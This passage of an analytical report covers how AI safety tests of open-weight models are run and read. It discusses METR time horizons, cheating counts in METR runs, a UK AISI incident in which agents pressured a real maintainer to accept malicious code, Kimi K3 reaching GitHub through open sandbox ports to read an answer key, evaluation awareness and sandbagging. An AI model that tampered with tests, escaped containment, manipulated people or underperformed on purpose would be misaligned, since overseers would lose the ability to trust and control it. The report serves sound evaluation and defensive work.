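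This was the right choice for judging what someone could do with a private copy, and for helping a company that plans to host the model work out which protections it must add. It doesn't show what people can do with GLM-5.2 through Z.ai. Chinese standards call for keyword lists on public services, so Z.ai's service probably has some filter, but CAISI's results can't show whether that filter covers biology.

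CAISI left the filters on around Claude and GPT-5.5, so its safeguard results compare American services with Chinese weights. This is a fair comparison of the versions an attacker can get, but it doesn't show that Z.ai cares less than Anthropic about protecting its own service, because CAISI didn't test Z.ai's service.

### The minimum a tester should report

Readers need five facts to know what a refusal rate measured:

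1. **Access path.** Testers should name the service and the host that ran the model. "Public API" is not enough if a router such as OpenRouter chose the host. For downloaded weights, they should name the version and any compression.
2. **Date.** Each model needs the date of its own run, because a publication date can be months later.
3. **Filters.** Testers should state whether filters were on, off or unknown, and how many refusals carried a filter flag or an error code.
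4. **Settings.** These include the reasoning level, the opening instructions, the length limit and the number of attempts at each prompt.
5. **Blank replies.** Testers should give their number and the reason the service returned for them, and state whether they counted as refusals, as wrong answers or not at all.

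## Autonomy results, where refusals say little

In biology and hacking tests, the harm starts with a person who wants a weapon or a break-in, but an AI agent doing an ordinary job can cause harm that nobody asked for. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests or use a password it finds in a stray file. The user has made no dangerous request, so the model has nothing to refuse. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure doesn't measure whether Beam would tamper with the tests in a programming job.

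Other safeguards have to protect against this kind of harm. The developer can train the model to stay within its instructions. Whoever runs the model can limit its permissions, such as by cutting off internet access, and can monitor what it does and stop it. Once a developer publishes the weights, the training is the only one of these safeguards that comes with the model, and the user becomes responsible for permissions and monitoring.

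UK AISI's *Incident Report* shows how much the user's own precautions can matter. In July 2026 the institute was testing several models on simulated networks, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' filters against hacking deliberately off. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped the runs within an hour. By then the agents' unsanctioned activity had been going on for three days, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. A small company running Kimi K3 on rented servers may not have a security team to notice such activity.

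After a model's weights are released, its training against overstepping may be more likely to stay intact than its refusals. Someone who wants a weapon has a reason to remove the refusals, but most users will run the model with whatever restraint its developer trained into it, since people who download an agent to write software have no reason to make it less obedient. The view that only capability counts is therefore weaker for accidents than for misuse.

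An autonomy test can measure how long and difficult a task the model can finish without help (ability) or whether it oversteps its instructions when it has the chance (tendency). A very able agent that follows its instructions may be safer than a less able one that doesn't.

### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit research institute in California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. The length is the time a human expert needs. For most tasks, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time, the curve has the form

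p(success) = σ(a − b log t),

where σ is the same function as in CAISI's capability scale, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which b log t equals a.

METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work unattended for two hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model can also fail tasks shorter than its horizon and complete longer ones. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic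 scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

In June 2025 METR published time horizons for two of Alibaba's Qwen models and four DeepSeek models. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks, and added a set of shorter tasks. The last two rows of the table show American models for comparison.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon in minutes (interval) | 80% horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
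| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 (1–5) | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 (2–11) | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 (9–35) | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 (14–51) | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 (11–42) | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 (13–64) | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 29 (13–58) | 4.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 92 (46–169) | 20.4 |

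METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. R1-0528 roughly matched a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was seven months older. OpenAI's o3, released six weeks before R1-0528, had a 50% horizon three times as long, but their intervals overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

A 50% horizon of 31 minutes also leaves some chance of success on much longer tasks. The curve implied by R1-0528's two figures gives it about a 29% chance on a task that takes a person two hours. For someone worried about the worst an agent might do, that chance is more relevant than the 50% horizon.

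METR added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its update log on the same day in November 2025. Their horizons were 58 minutes and 2 hours 53 minutes, again a factor of three. The log runs to May 2026 and lists no later Chinese model. UK AISI provides indirect evidence about Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which performed about as well on long simulated network attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, a model seven months older. METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. GLM-5.2's horizon may therefore be hours long, but only if its skill at attacking networks carries over to other software work.

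METR's method may make the Chinese models look weaker than they are. METR spent about one working day per model on elicitation, less than on some earlier models, and reached all six through OpenRouter. *How far behind are open models?* explains that METR uses third-party hosts for Chinese models to keep its test tasks private, and that faults at a host can lower the scores. But the same analysis found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, so a wide gap on METR's partly private tasks isn't surprising.

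Ratios between horizons can mislead too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length barely affected its difficulty for AI. Outside that range, longer tasks were harder. Three of the four DeepSeek horizons fall inside the range and the fourth is just above it, so the rise from 18 minutes to 31 probably reflects little real progress. The step from R1-0528 to o3 lies almost entirely above the range, so it represents a larger difference in ability than a threefold increase within it would.

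The human times are also uncertain. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Comparisons between models tested on the same tasks are therefore probably more reliable than any one model's figure in minutes.

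The gap to the leading models is becoming harder to express in this way. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure in public models.

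### Whether a model oversteps when it could

METR's 2025 tests also produced some evidence about what the models tend to do, because METR had to remove cheating before scoring the runs. An AI monitor gave each run a suspicion score out of ten, and METR's staff read the transcripts that scored eight or more. They found 15 cheating attempts by R1-0528, 10 by V3, 6 by V3-0324, 3 by Qwen2-72B, and 2 each by R1 and Qwen2.5-72B. Most often the model wrote an answer to fit the test cases or changed the testing code, despite instructions not to. None of the attempts earned full marks.

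R1-0528 therefore cheated in at least 1.4% of its 1,048 runs, compared with 0.2% for R1. Chance would be unlikely to explain the difference if the runs were independent, but each model attempted every task eight times, so two tempting tasks could have supplied all 15 cases. A more capable model may also notice more ways to cheat, so the counts reflect ability as well as tendency. The counts are also minimums, because METR's staff did not read the runs with lower suspicion scores.

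Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the company trained R1-0528 to leave testing code alone. If it did, the 15 attempts are evidence that the safeguard sometimes failed, though it may have prevented many others. If it didn't, the attempts are what one might expect from a model trained to score well on programming tasks.

Reflection AI's report on Beam assesses loss of control separately from biological, chemical and cyber risks, and includes an outside test by Gray Swan for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. But Beam's "Limited" rating for loss of control is only relative to comparable open-weight models, so Beam could keep that rating even if it and those models all tampered with their tests equally often.

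To estimate a tendency, a tester also has to count the runs in which nothing went wrong. UK AISI did so after its July incident. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even these rates apply mainly to that exercise. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, which may have pushed it towards forbidden ones. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so one bad run made others more likely. Small changes in conditions can matter as much as the choice of model. In the Anzen audit, for instance, Kimi K3 argued for undermining human control far more often in one setup than in the other.

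### How Kimi K3 reached the internet during a test

In August 2026 news outlets reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment, which they wrongly described as British. Frontier Security, an American company, ran the test and disclosed the result. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* described the environment as UK AISI's, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* placed the test itself in the UK. Frontier did build its sandbox with Inspect, UK AISI's software for testing AI models.

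Frontier wanted to measure K3's skill at defending computer systems. According to it-daily's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes Security Sandbox*, the sandbox allowed outgoing connections on ports 443 and 53, which normally carry encrypted web traffic and internet address lookups. K3 examined these settings, found it could reach GitHub, and downloaded the benchmark's official files. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reported that K3 then read the solution from its own disk. K3 did not break into any system, and the OECD's monitor classed the event as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm followed.

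According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier called the open connections a leak in the sandbox, while UK AISI replied that people who use Inspect are responsible for configuring it. Callahan (2026) writes in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* that Frontier believed it was using the default settings. Callahan also writes that Inspect runs a model's tools with no sandbox unless the user chooses one, and that the settings it generates for its standard sandbox restrict internet access. If that is right, the connections were open because of someone's configuration rather than a flaw in the software. Frontier could still reasonably argue that a tester who changes nothing should get the safest settings.

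Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also blamed the model, telling Wired that K3's use of the loophole suggested it lacked other models' internal guardrails. To establish that, Frontier would have to offer other models the same loophole and compare the results. That summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left their test environments and broke into real companies' systems. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (Chatham House, 2026) notes that OpenAI's models reportedly got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

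Frontier argued that those cases were different because the American models were unreleased or the testers had lowered their safeguards. This is only a partial answer, because in UK AISI's own incident the agent overstepped even with Mythos 5's training in place. The institute had only switched off filters that stop people from misusing a model for hacking. Frontier's stronger point is that anyone can download K3, so a harmful tendency in its weights will turn up wherever people run it.

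K3's one success in ten attempts at a simulated network attack is much better evidence of what it can do than copying a public file, which takes almost no hacking skill. Singer, however, told Bloomberg that the missing guardrails made K3 "a very good hacking model".

The open connection was a fault in the test, and it would have spoiled the score of any model that used it. Whether the episode also exposed a missing safeguard depends partly on K3's instructions. If K3 was told not to use outside help, it disobeyed, as the DeepSeek models did when they edited METR's testing code, but if it was told only to find a solution, it did as instructed. Frontier's researchers called its behaviour specification gaming, which means pursuing the goal the test measures rather than following the intended method. A developer that rewards a model only for correct answers during training may unintentionally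 produce this behaviour.

A tester could leave the same connection open on purpose and run K3 many times, changing only the instructions. If K3 went online even when told not to, it would have no reliable safeguard against doing so. If it went online only when the instructions didn't mention the internet, it would have learned to obey explicit limits but not to infer them, and a user could prevent much of the trouble by stating those limits. UK AISI had given its agents no such limits in July, because earlier models trained to behave well had not seemed to need them.

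Users should not rely on instructions alone. Frontier recommends blocking network access by default, allowing only the connections a task needs, and checking what the model did as well as its final answer. UK AISI drew similar lessons from its own incident and concluded that good containment should not depend on the model respecting its boundaries.

### When a model recognises a test

Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Tests often contain clues, such as an invented company name or a task with one neat solution.

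Suppose an agent oversteps in 20% of runs when it treats the setting as real, never oversteps when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. Testers would see it overstep in 2% of runs, a tenth of the rate that users would experience. In 50 runs, they would have about a 36% chance of seeing no overstepping.

Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour worse. OpenAI described a hacking exercise in which testers told its models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them some. The fictional target shared its name with a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. UK AISI could not determine how far the agents in its own incident believed they were in a fictional scenario. K3 might similarly have considered the answer key acceptable to use in an exercise, and might have been more careful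 on a customer's network, so its behaviour in Frontier's sandbox is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

A clean result, in which the model never oversteps, is especially hard to interpret when the developer's training aims are unknown. The developer may have trained the model to respect limits in general. It may have trained the model on scenarios like the tester's, perhaps copied from public tests, so that the model behaves well only in those. Or it may have done neither, and the model failed to notice the loophole. A system card could help by describing the training and reporting how the model behaved in disguised tests. Without one, a tester can at least check the last explanation by openly asking the model to find the loophole. If it can't, the model stayed within limits because it lacked the ability to do otherwise.

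Ability scores can also mislead, because a model might deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. METR cautioned that its tests of the DeepSeek and Qwen models were not robust to this. A short time horizon is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a long one is that it is capable.

Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but a model may recognise one without mentioning it. With open-weight models, testers can also plant the same loophole in a series of settings that look less and less like a test, and run exactly the same model in each. If the model exploits the loophole more often as the clues disappear, its good behaviour in the obvious tests depended on those clues, whatever the developer intended.
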